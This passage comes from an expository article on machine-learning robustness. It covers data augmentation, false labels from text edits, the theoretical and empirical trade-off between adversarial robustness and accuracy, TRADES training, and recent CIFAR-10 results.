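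The researchers tested DAIR on two tasks where the label changes with the input. In one, a model tracks what a user wants during a conversation, such as a booking at a named place. The altered copies scrambled names, such as "cambridge" into "bmcedrgia", and the correct record of the conversation changed to match. The other task was answering questions about photographs from which an editor had removed a relevant object. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

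| Training method | Conversations, original test | Conversations, unfamiliar names | Edited photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 54.8 | 48.4 | 45.9 |
| Plain augmentation | 59.2 | 53.1 | 48.3 |
| Augmentation with a penalty on output differences | 51.2 | 40.5 | 48.2 |
| DAIR | 60.0 | 56.1 | 49.8 |

The penalty on output differences did the most harm in conversations, where the model has to copy the name into its answer. DAIR's advantage over plain augmentation was largest on unfamiliar names.

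Huang and colleagues also prove that plain augmentation may leave a model relying on a spurious feature even with unlimited data. In their regression example, the original data contain a feature that equals the answer but disappears at test time. The altered copies only weaken this feature, by halving it and adding a little noise. With the variances they chose, augmentation gives the spurious feature a weight of 0.70 and the genuine feature a weight of 0.48, when the right weights are 0 and 1. DAIR approaches the right weights as $\lambda$ grows, and plain augmentation would too if the copies contained enough noise. In an experiment with rotated digits, consistency penalties did not help once the training copies covered every rotation in the test.

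### Common text changes and false labels

Most programs that alter text can't check whether the text's label is still correct. The table lists the main kinds of change and one way each can make a label wrong.

| Change | How a program makes it | How the label can become false |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | Delete, insert, swap or replace characters | "The plot is now clear" becomes "The plot is not clear" |
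| Synonym replacement | Replace words with synonyms from a thesaurus | A friendly "love" becomes an obscenity |
| Word deletion | Remove each word with a small probability | "Not good" becomes "good" |
| Word swapping | Exchange the positions of words | "Man that is terrible" becomes "That man is terrible" |
| Back-translation | Translate into another language and back | A swear word comes back as "hell", which makes an offensive post mild |
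| Paraphrase | Have a language model reword the text | A clinical note gains invented blood pressure readings |

The examples of synonyms, swapping and back-translation come from *Noisy Self-Training with Data Augmentations for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection Tasks* by Leite, Scarton and Silva (2023). The synonym program also turned "me" into "pine tree state", a nickname for Maine, presumably because the state's abbreviation is ME. A thesaurus lists the senses of a word, but the program may pick one the writer didn't mean.

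Language models usually write more fluent copies, which can make false ones harder to spot. In a hypothetical example from Feder and colleagues, a caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A model imitating that caregiver's style may add blood pressure readings to another patient's note. They suggest giving the model that patient's recorded measurements. Developers also use paraphrases in consistency penalties for reward models, where the same kind of error can occur.

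Inserting words carries a similar risk. *Data Augmentation Approaches in Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 survey, describes a more cautious version for legal documents that inserts sentences from other documents with the same label.

#### How common false labels are

In *EDA*, Wei and Zou (2019) tested a mixture of synonym replacement, insertion, swapping and deletion on five classification tasks. To check whether the altered sentences still fit their labels, they trained a network on unaltered product reviews, then compared its internal representations of test sentences and their altered copies. The copies lay close to the originals, which they took as evidence that most labels were still correct. But a network that ignores "not" would also place "good" and "not good" close together, so this check can miss changes that reverse a sentence's meaning.

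Leite and colleagues compared a classifier's outputs on tweets before and after alteration. Synonym replacement, word swapping and back-translation each changed the predicted class in 23% to 24% of cases. This isn't the rate of false labels, because some of the changes were mistakes the classifier made on harmless edits, and augmentation should correct those mistakes. Other labels may have become false without the predicted class changing. People would have to read the copies to measure the rate directly.

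#### What false labels do

Some false labels are tolerable if the altered copies add enough variety. *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP*, a 2023 survey, defines "safety" as the probability that a label stays correct after the text is changed. It reports that random swapping and deletion are less safe than synonym replacement and insertion but have improved accuracy more.

Accuracy also depends on how much of the text is changed. Wei and Zou found that altering about 10% of the words worked well, while replacing too many words with synonyms or deleting up to half of them reduced accuracy. At moderate settings, their mixture of edits raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 79.9% with 500 training examples, but only from 87.8% to 88.6% with the full datasets.

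They used older networks and expected smaller gains for models already trained on large amounts of text. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* tested the same mixture on BERT. With ten examples per class, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 81.5% on news topics but fell from 67.3% to 59.4% on Amazon reviews. With 2,500 per class, it fell from 73.2% to 69.2% on Yahoo! Answers questions. False labels may explain part of these losses, though correctly labelled copies can also reduce accuracy.

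Offensive language is particularly difficult because a single word can decide the label. Leite and colleagues trained models on tweets labelled by an earlier model, with and without altered copies. On one dataset, training without copies raised BERT's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken detections, from 77.2 to 78.7, while training with them raised it only to between 78.1 and 78.3. Most other models also did best without copies, although RoBERTa-large improved slightly with some of them. The differences are small, and repeated runs of the same method often varied by several tenths of a point.

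False labels from augmentation can do more harm than random labeling errors, because a program may repeat the same mistake. If it deletes each word with probability 0.1, a sentence with a single "not" will lose that word in about one copy in ten. Keeping the old label on these copies trains the model to ignore negation, which is the overstability described earlier.

One remedy is to discard copies when a model trained on the original data is not confident of their label. But this may remove harmless changes that confuse the model, which are the most useful for training, and keep harmful changes that it overlooks. *On-the-fly Denoising for Data Augmentation in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) points out that an edit may also weaken a label without reversing it, for example by making a positive review less positive. Its method adjusts the labels of doubtful copies instead of discarding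 them. For offensive language, Leite and colleagues suggest replacing offensive words only with other offensive words, but this would not help with insults that contain no offensive words.

### Averaging over a group of changes

Augmentation can also help when there is no spurious feature to remove. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, a 2025 paper, distinguishes the usual purpose of augmentation, which is to enlarge a dataset so that the model fits less of the noise in the data, from that of removing bias caused by hidden factors that influence both the input and the outcome.

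Chen, Dobriban and Lee explain the usual purpose of data augmentation with group theory. A group is a set of changes that includes doing nothing. For every change, the set contains one that undoes it, and making any two changes in a row has the same effect as a single change in the set. For example, reversing a list of numbers and leaving it alone form a group. Deleting words can't belong to a group, because the deleted words can't be recovered from the remaining text.

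Their main theory assumes that the data are symmetric. This means that altered examples, with their labels, follow exactly the same distribution as the originals. Let $h(X)$ be any estimate computed from the data $X$, and let $\bar h(X)$ be its average over all the changes $g$ in the group. The two have the same mean, and

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[h(X)\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big[\bar h(X)\big] + \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\mathrm{Var}_g\big[h(gX)\big]\Big].$$

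The last term is the variance due to which version of the data one happened to collect. Averaging removes this variance without adding bias, so the expected squared error falls or stays the same.

In one simulation, the task is to estimate the means of 100 noisy numbers. The true means read the same forwards and backwards, so the first and last numbers have the same mean, as do the second and second-to-last. Averaging each pair combines two independent readings, which halves the squared error.

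#### Using only some of the changes

Some groups are too large to use in full. Ten items, for example, can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. *Data Augmentation* (Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka, 2026) proves that a small random sample of changes can be enough for certain classical estimators. The required sample size is roughly proportional to $r/r_{\text{inv}}$, where $r$ is the number of independent functions available to the estimator and $r_{\text{inv}}$ is the number that remain if only invariant ones are allowed.

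For weighted sums of ten items, $r = 10$. A sum is unaffected by reordering only if all its weights are equal, so $r_{\text{inv}} = 1$. A number of random orderings on the scale of ten, rather than millions, then gives nearly the full statistical benefit, but the estimator is only approximately invariant. Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that if the set of available functions is rich enough, guaranteeing exact invariance requires the whole group of changes.

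Altered copies also contain less information than the same number of new examples. Sixteen variants of one essay, for example, are evidence about only that essay. *The geometry of invariant learning*, a 2026 paper, notes that copies of the same example depend on each other, which violates the independence assumption behind standard guarantees about performance on new inputs.

#### When the data are not symmetric

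If the data aren't symmetric, averaging still reduces variance but may introduce bias. Suppose that the first and last numbers in the list have true means that differ by $\delta$, and that one has $n$ noisy readings of each, with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error for each mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \ \text{ without averaging}, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{2n} + \frac{\delta^2}{4} \ \text{ with averaging}.$$

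Averaging helps only if the number of readings, $n$, is less than $2\sigma^2/\delta^2$. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the limit is 50. At 10 readings, averaging lowers the error from 0.10 to 0.06. At 200, it raises the error from 0.005 to 0.0125, because more data reduces the variance but not the bias.

Chen and colleagues prove more general bounds of this kind, in which the possible bias depends on how much the altered data differ from the originals. This could help explain why Wei and Zou's gains were larger on small datasets, although a model trained on a large dataset also has less overfitting to correct.

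The data aren't symmetric when augmentation removes a spurious feature. In the two-feature example, length predicts quality in the original essays but not in the altered ones. If the model will mark essays like the originals, giving length no weight is therefore a bias, and it raises the error from 0.33 to 0.50 however many essays there are. If length is unrelated to quality in all future essays, the same weights are the best possible.

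## The case that robustness costs accuracy

In the two-feature example, ignoring length made the model worse on ordinary essays because length carried real information about quality. Research on image classifiers generalized this idea. It found that more accurate classifiers are often easier to fool, which led to a proof that for some data no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust.

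### Eighteen image classifiers

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 classifiers given ordinary training for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. AlexNet, from 2012, had a standard accuracy of 56.9%, and NASNet, from 2017, had the highest at 82.7%.

For each network, Su and colleagues took 1,000 test photographs, dropped those it misclassified, and searched for the smallest change that made it output a wrong category chosen at random. A network is more robust if fooling it takes a larger change. One attack, I-FGSM, repeatedly adjusts the pixels towards the wrong category while keeping the largest change to any single pixel small. Another, C&W, keeps the total (Euclidean) distance from the original photograph small. Both attacks succeeded almost every time, so the researchers compared the sizes of the changes instead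 of the success rates. They also used CLEVER, a score that estimates the smallest change that would fool the network without running an attack.

All three measures gave a similar pattern. For I-FGSM, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and standard accuracy $A$, the fitted curve was

$$\text{smallest harmful change} = 0.029\,\ln(1 - A) + 0.062.$$

This gives about 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet. Each halving of the error rate lowers the change by 0.02.

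The curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because Su and colleagues fitted it to only six of the networks, those on the Pareto frontier. No other network beat any of these six on both accuracy and robustness. A curve fitted to networks selected this way will always slope downwards, because any network that was both less accurate and less robust than another would have been excluded, so only the shape of the curve is a finding.

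The remaining networks fit the pattern less well. MobileNet-0.50-160 was about as accurate as AlexNet, at 59.1%, but was among the easiest to fool, while AlexNet was the hardest. Within three families of similar networks, the deeper ones were generally more accurate and slightly more robust to I-FGSM. Su and colleagues concluded that a network's architecture matters more for robustness than its size.

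Su and colleagues ruled out the possibility that more accurate networks seemed less robust only because they were attacked on harder photographs. The attack skips photographs that a network misclassifies, so a weaker network is tested on easier ones. When they repeated the comparison on 327 photographs that all 18 networks classified correctly, they found the same trend. They argue that accuracy requires sensitivity to small details, which an attacker can change. For example, a network needs that sensitivity to tell similar breeds of dog apart.

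The curve also can't continue far beyond the networks in the study. It reaches zero at an accuracy of 88.2%, where any change at all would fool the network. But *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary image classifiers, reports a best standard accuracy of 91.0% on ImageNet.

A correlation across architectures doesn't show what would happen if one of these networks were trained for robustness. *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traces a separate trade-off curve for each architecture by minimising different mixtures of the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss. Su and colleagues' data contain only one point for each architecture, from training on the ordinary loss alone. *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (2022) nevertheless cites these data in support of a general conflict between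 accuracy and robustness.

Later networks have improved the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Bunzel lists an ImageNet network from 2024, trained for robustness, with a standard accuracy of 78.8% and a worst-case robust accuracy of 62.1% when each pixel may change by up to 4/255. It beats AlexNet on both measures, because AlexNet's standard accuracy is below 62.1% and robust accuracy never exceeds standard accuracy, whatever the limit on pixel changes.

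### One network, trained two ways

A cleaner test keeps the architecture and data fixed and changes only the training. Tsipras and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They used an attack to measure worst-case robust accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Largest change to any pixel | Ordinary training: standard | Ordinary training: worst-case | Adversarial training: standard | Adversarial training: worst-case |
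|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.2 | 1.0 | 89.6 | 69.9 |
| 4/255 | 92.2 | 0.1 | 86.5 | 57.8 |
| 8/255 | 92.2 | 0.0 | 79.6 | 41.9 |

Adding unaltered photographs to each training batch recovered part of the lost standard accuracy. At the 8/255 limit, standard accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.7%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%.

The effect of adversarial training on standard accuracy also depended on the amount of training data. With few examples, it sometimes raised accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. As the number of examples grew, the gain shrank and then became a loss. Averaging over imperfect symmetries likewise helps when data is scarce and hurts when it is plentiful.

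These experiments can't establish a trade-off by themselves. As defined earlier, $S(a)$ is the best standard accuracy of any model whose robust accuracy is at least $a$. The standard accuracy of a trained network with robust accuracy of at least $a$ is only a lower bound on $S(a)$, because a better network may exist. Showing that $S(a)$ falls as $a$ rises requires an upper bound that applies to every classifier, and so far that has required artificial data.

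### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, which are equally common. Each input is a list of $d + 1$ numbers:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

The feature $x_1$ agrees with the label $y$ with probability $p$, for example 0.95. Each of the other $d$ features is noisy and has mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small and positive. All the features are independent given the label.

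Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$. The sign of any one feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so the mean is three standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average therefore matches the label with probability $\Phi(3)$, or about 99.9%, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

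If an adversary can shift every feature by up to 0.06, twice the mean, it can move each weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This changes the mean of the average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The sign of the average then matches the label with probability $\Phi(-3)$, or about 0.1%.

The same shift is too small to change the sign of $x_1$, which is always $+1$ or $-1$ and would need to move by 1 to reach zero. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is therefore right 95% of the time on both ordinary and altered inputs.

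#### The bound

It might seem that a cleverer combination of features could get the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues prove that it can't. If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least $1 - \delta$, and the adversary can shift each feature by at least $2\eta$, then

$$\text{worst-case robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

At $p = 0.95$, the fraction equals 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has $\delta = 0.01$, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. The limit rises to 76% at 96% standard accuracy and to 95% at 95% standard accuracy. The classifier that uses only $x_1$ achieves this last limit.

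The proof uses the fact that the shift gives the weak features of an example from class $+1$ exactly the distribution they have in class $-1$. An attacked example whose $x_1$ is right is therefore indistinguishable from an ordinary example of the other class whose $x_1$ is wrong. The classifier must give both the same label, so it is right on one exactly when it is wrong on the other.

Let $u$ be the classifier's error rate on ordinary examples where $x_1$ is right, and $v$ its error rate where $x_1$ is wrong. Then

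$$\text{standard error} = p\,u + (1-p)\,v, \qquad \text{accuracy under this attack} = p\,v + (1-p)\,u.$$

Since $p$ is at least one half, the second expression is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the first, which gives the bound. With $p = 0.95$ and a standard error rate of 1%, the classifier does best under attack by making all its errors on the 5% of examples where $x_1$ is wrong. Its error rate there is $v = 0.20$, so its accuracy under attack is $0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.19$.

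The bound doesn't depend on the amount of training data, so collecting more would not remove the conflict. But the loss of standard accuracy it requires in this task is small. Rearranged, the bound is that $S(a)$ is at most $1 - a/19$. A robust accuracy of 50% rules out a standard accuracy above 97.4%, and even 95% robust accuracy requires giving up only 5 points of standard accuracy. The loss on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit was larger, at 12.6 points.

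#### What training does with the weak features

Tsipras and colleagues also prove that ordinary training can produce the fragile solution. They consider a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to separate the classes by a margin, when $p$ is at most 0.975 and $\eta$ is at least $4/\sqrt{d}$. Ordinary training gives it over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training sets the weights on all the weak features to zero, which makes both accuracies equal to $p$.

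Tsipras and colleagues found something similar in a small experiment with real data, in which they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the digit, while adversarial training ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. They then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels and gradually added weaker ones. Beyond a certain point, each addition raised standard accuracy and lowered robust accuracy.

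### What the proof assumes

The conflict disappears if $p = 1$, because a classifier that reads only $x_1$ would then be perfectly accurate on both ordinary and altered inputs. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their task therefore assumes no classifier is both robust and nearly perfect. Critics often dispute this assumption for real data, since people seem able to recognise objects in slightly altered photographs. Tsipras and colleagues answer that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using details that people ignore. They add that even where a perfect classifier exists, current networks may rely on fragile features.

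Another assumption is that the adversary's changes preserve the label. This is true by definition in the artificial task, because the label is fixed before the features. But an attacked example might have $x_1 = +1$ and weak features that average $-0.03$. Among ordinary examples like this, the odds in favour of class $-1$ are more than three million to one. A judge who saw only the altered input and understood all the features would conclude that the label was now $-1$. Calling the change harmless makes sense only if the weak features are irrelevant to what the label is supposed to mean, as with a caregiver's writing style in a clinical note.

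The size of the trade-off also depends on the weak features being independent. Pooling 10,000 readings works because their errors cancel. If each pair of errors had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the average would be about 0.1 instead of 0.01, and its sign would be right only 62% of the time. The most accurate classifier would then follow $x_1$ in practically every case, and would also be robust. The theorem would still be true, but a robust classifier would give up almost no accuracy.

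Finally, the adversary can shift every weak feature at once. If it could shift only 1,000 of the 10,000 by 0.06, the average would still have the right sign 99.2% of the time. This is relevant to text, where an attacker may be able to replace only a few words. But a single word can matter much more than one weak feature does here, so limiting the number of edits does not guarantee robustness.

### Natural error and boundary error

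Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the conflict into a training method. They start by dividing worst-case robust error, which is one minus worst-case robust accuracy, into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong when they are unchanged. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that some allowed change would push across its decision boundary, the line where its output switches classes. No input can belong to both groups, so the two shares add up to the robust error. The word counter described earlier got one of ten original essays wrong, and got six others right until an editor changed their length. Its natural error is 10%,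 its boundary error is 60%, and its robust error is 70%.

Reducing a classifier's error on unaltered inputs (natural error) can increase its error under attack (robust error). In Zhang and colleagues' example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates between stripes of width $\varepsilon$. The adversary can move an input by up to $\varepsilon$, far enough to reach a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error but a robust error of 100%. One that always outputs the positive class has an error of 50% on both measures.

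This example is weaker evidence than Tsipras and colleagues' task that robustness must reduce accuracy. Moving an input into the next stripe changes its correct class, but the robust error still treats the old class as correct, so it counts a classifier's correct response to the change as a mistake.

#### Deriving the TRADES loss

Neither part of the error is suitable for training, because counts of mistakes jump between whole numbers and don't indicate how to adjust the model. Zhang and colleagues replace each part with a smoother upper bound. Suppose the classes are $+1$ and $-1$, and the model outputs a score $f(x)$ whose sign is its predicted class. Let $\phi$ be a nonnegative loss that is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or below, such as $\phi(a) = \max(1 - a, 0)$.

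If the model is wrong on $x$, then $y f(x) \le 0$ and $\phi(y f(x))$ is at least 1. The average of $\phi(y f(x))$ is therefore at least the natural error.

If the model is right on $x$ but an allowed change $x'$ crosses the boundary, then $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ have different signs, or the second is zero. Their product is then at most zero, and multiplying it by a positive number $\beta$ doesn't change that. So the largest value of $\phi(\beta f(x) f(x'))$ over the allowed changes is at least 1, and its average covers the boundary error. Adding the two gives

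$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(y f(x)\big) + \max_{x'} \phi\big(\beta f(x) f(x')\big)\Big].$$

Zhang and colleagues prove a sharper bound for a broad class of losses, and show that no tighter bound of that form holds for every data distribution and every model.

For tasks with more than two classes, they use the same idea with the weight outside the second term:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \beta \max_{x'} D\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

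Here $D$ measures the mismatch between two outputs, and $\beta$ is the weight that Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$. TRADES is a form of consistency regularization that uses the worst copy instead of a random one. Ordinary adversarial training compares the output on the altered input with the label, whereas the second term of TRADES compares it with the output on the original. Like other consistency penalties, that term works on unlabelled data.

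At each training step, the program copies a photograph and adds a tiny amount of random noise to the copy, because an identical copy would give it no direction in which to start. It then alters the copy in ten small steps that increase the mismatch, keeping every pixel within the limit. Finally, it adjusts the model to lower the whole loss. If $\beta$ is zero, this is ordinary training.

#### What the weight does in practice

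Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with different weights, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.031, or about 8/255. They measured worst-case robust accuracy with a 20-step attack.

| Weight $\beta$ | Standard accuracy (%) | Worst-case robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.9 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

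As the weight grew, each added point of robust accuracy came with a larger loss of standard accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 added about 18 points of robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy by 4 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 added 6 points of robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy by 5. On handwritten digits, with a limit of 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 added 4.6 points of robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the trade-off depends heavily on the task.

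With ordinary training, a larger network reached 95.3% standard accuracy. With TRADES, it reached 88.6% standard and 49.1% robust accuracy at a robustness weight of 1, and 84.9% and 56.6% at a weight of 6. An earlier adversarially trained network had reached 87.3% and 47.0%. TRADES at a weight of 1 beat that network on both measures, so some of the standard accuracy lost in earlier experiments was due to the training method.

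### How the image results have changed

The best figures on CIFAR-10 are now much higher than those in the experiments above. Researchers usually report these newer figures at the 8/255 limit against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 93.7% standard and 73.7% robust accuracy by training a very large network mostly on computer-generated images. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, then raised the record for robust accuracy to 75.3% without further training. Their method replaces small deviations in a network's internal features with the feature's average value. These deviations carry little information about the image, but attackers can exploit them. Standard accuracy hardly changed, so the earlier record was not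 the highest robust accuracy possible at that level of standard accuracy.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues used the TRADES loss to train a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It reached 95.8% standard and 75.0% robust accuracy, the best combination of the two. Its standard accuracy was slightly above the 95.3% of Zhang and colleagues' ordinary network from 2019.

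Extra data improved both standard and robust accuracy. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer only on the real CIFAR-10 photographs, it reached 77.2% standard accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy against a 40-step attack. When nine in ten of its training images were computer-generated, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. The weight in the TRADES loss also had a different effect than in 2019. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered standard accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 71%.

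Small networks have improved less. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists two methods, from 2020 and 2023, that reached 81% to 82% standard accuracy and 49% to 50% accuracy against AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues' small network had similar figures in 2019, though its robustness was measured against a weaker attack.

Robust networks still have lower standard accuracy than ordinary ones. The best ordinary network on CIFAR-10 reaches 99.5%, about 4 points above Wu and colleagues' transformer. Bunzel compared 41 robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture, and all 41 were less accurate on unaltered photographs, by an average of 7.9 points and at least 2.2. These figures may understate the loss of accuracy for some networks, because Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracies from published sources, and some of the robust networks had extra training data. On CIFAR-100,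 a similar dataset with 100 categories, the average gap for matching architectures was 14.0 points.

Part of the remaining robust error may come from changes that do not preserve the label. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from networks of different sizes and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off at around 90%, regardless of computing power. To find out why, three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered photographs that had fooled their best network. They judged that 727 no longer recognisably showed the original category. In 39% of those cases, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong category. If the people classified all the other altered photographs correctly, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

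Three people from one research team are a small sample, but the check allows a rough correction. Without the 727 photographs, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.5% to 96.5%. The gap between them remains about 17 points.

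## Whether the cost can be avoided

The best robust image networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones, but this may be due to current datasets and training methods rather than an inherent conflict between robustness and accuracy. If so, more data or better training would eliminate the difference in accuracy.

### The distance between classes

Tsipras and colleagues' proof relies on two classes that an adversary can make hard to tell apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is true of classes of real images. For each image, they found the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference at any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest distances in each dataset.

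| Dataset | Usual limit on the adversary | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, such as three of the 73,257 images in SVHN.

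An accurate and robust classifier exists if images from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart and the adversary can move an image by less than $r$. The classifier finds the nearest image that any class could contain and chooses that image's class. If the adversary alters a picture of a cat, the result is less than $r$ from the original and more than $r$ from any image in another class, so the output is still "cat". In CIFAR-10, the classes are 0.212 apart, more than the required 0.062. Even in SVHN, the separation is three times the adversary's limit, and twice is enough. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to these tasks.

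The proof assumes knowledge of every image each class could contain, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that closer pairs must be rare if none appear in the test sets.

A bigger problem is that the condition is easy to meet. Two unrelated photographs nearly always differ a lot at some pixel, so a collection of photographs could meet the condition even if its labels were random, in which case no classifier could do better than chance on new photographs. The distances therefore show that robustness is possible on these images, but not that a network can learn it from examples.

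*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a perfectly robust classifier can exist but take an impossible amount of data to find. In its construction, one fragile feature always has the same sign as the label, so a simple classifier that uses only this feature is perfectly accurate. The other features are robust, because each is $+1$ or $-1$ and the adversary can't reverse its sign. They also determine the label, but through an unknown function. Thirty such features have over a billion combinations, and if the function could be anything, knowing the label of one combination wouldn't help predict the label of another.

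For text, the equivalent condition is that no altered text can come from two originals with different labels. Typos can violate this condition: "The plot is now clear" and "The plot is not clear" both become "The plot is no clear" when one letter is missing, so no classifier can correctly label every such variant of both sentences.

Yang and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the difficulty lies in learning. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network was 99.8% accurate on its training photographs but 83.5% accurate on new ones. Under attack, those figures fell to 93.5% and 43.5%, so the network's robustness on its training photographs did not fully carry over to new ones.

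Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, recovered some of the lost accuracy. On SVHN, with the TRADES loss at a robustness weight of 3, it raised standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and worst-case robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout still had 2.6 points higher standard accuracy, at 96.7%. Dropout was less reliable on CIFAR-10, where it slightly lowered the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network.

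### Too few examples

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) prove in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adding correctly labelled copies can increase the error on ordinary inputs, even when a single predictor is best on both ordinary and altered ones. This happens when there are too few examples to determine the predictor, so training has to choose among many that fit. In their analysis, training chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

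#### An example with three weights

Here is a version of their example with specific numbers. The right score for an input is $2x_1 + 0x_2 + 2x_3$, so the right weights are $(2, 0, 2)$. The adversary may add 1 to both $x_1$ and $x_2$ and subtract 1 from $x_3$. This changes the right score by $2 + 0 - 2 = 0$, so every input keeps its label, and a model with the right weights makes no errors with or without the change.

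The only training example is $(0, 0, 1)$, with a score of 2. It determines the third weight but does not constrain the other two, so ordinary training sets them to zero, giving the weights $(0, 0, 2)$. The altered copy is $(1, 1, 0)$, also with a score of 2. Fitting it as well requires $w_1 + w_2 = 2$.

On a graph of the first two weights, the right answer is the point $(2, 0)$ and ordinary training gives the origin. The copy restricts the solution to the line through $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. The point on this line with the smallest weights is the one closest to the origin, $(1, 1)$.

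This point is closer to the right answer than the origin is, at a distance of 1.4 instead of 2. But the standard error may count a mistake in one weight more heavily than a mistake in another. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated with mean 0, and that $x_2$ varies more, with a variance of 5 compared with 1 for $x_1$. The average squared error is then

$$(w_1 - 2)^2 + 5w_2^2,$$

which is 4 at the origin and 6 at $(1, 1)$. To fit the copy, training gave some weight to $x_2$, which should have none, and $x_2$ is the feature where a wrong weight does the most damage.

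The copy still makes the model more robust. The adversary's change should leave the output the same, but it lowers the ordinary model's output by 2, so that model's worst-case squared error is at least 8. The change doesn't affect the model trained with the copy, so its worst-case error is also 6. Augmentation has improved robustness but reduced standard accuracy, although the right weights would have made the model both robust and accurate.

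In general, if the right weights are $w_1^*$ and $w_2^*$ with a positive sum, and the features' variances are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the copy raises the standard error exactly when

$$s_2\,(w_1^* - 3w_2^*) > s_1\,(3w_1^* - w_2^*).$$

If every variance had been 1, the copy would have lowered the error from 4 to 2 instead. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that copies never raise the standard error in their setting if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, or if the examples and copies together determine every weight. With enough data, therefore, copies don't raise the error, whereas in the earlier two-feature example, ignoring length raised it however many essays there were.

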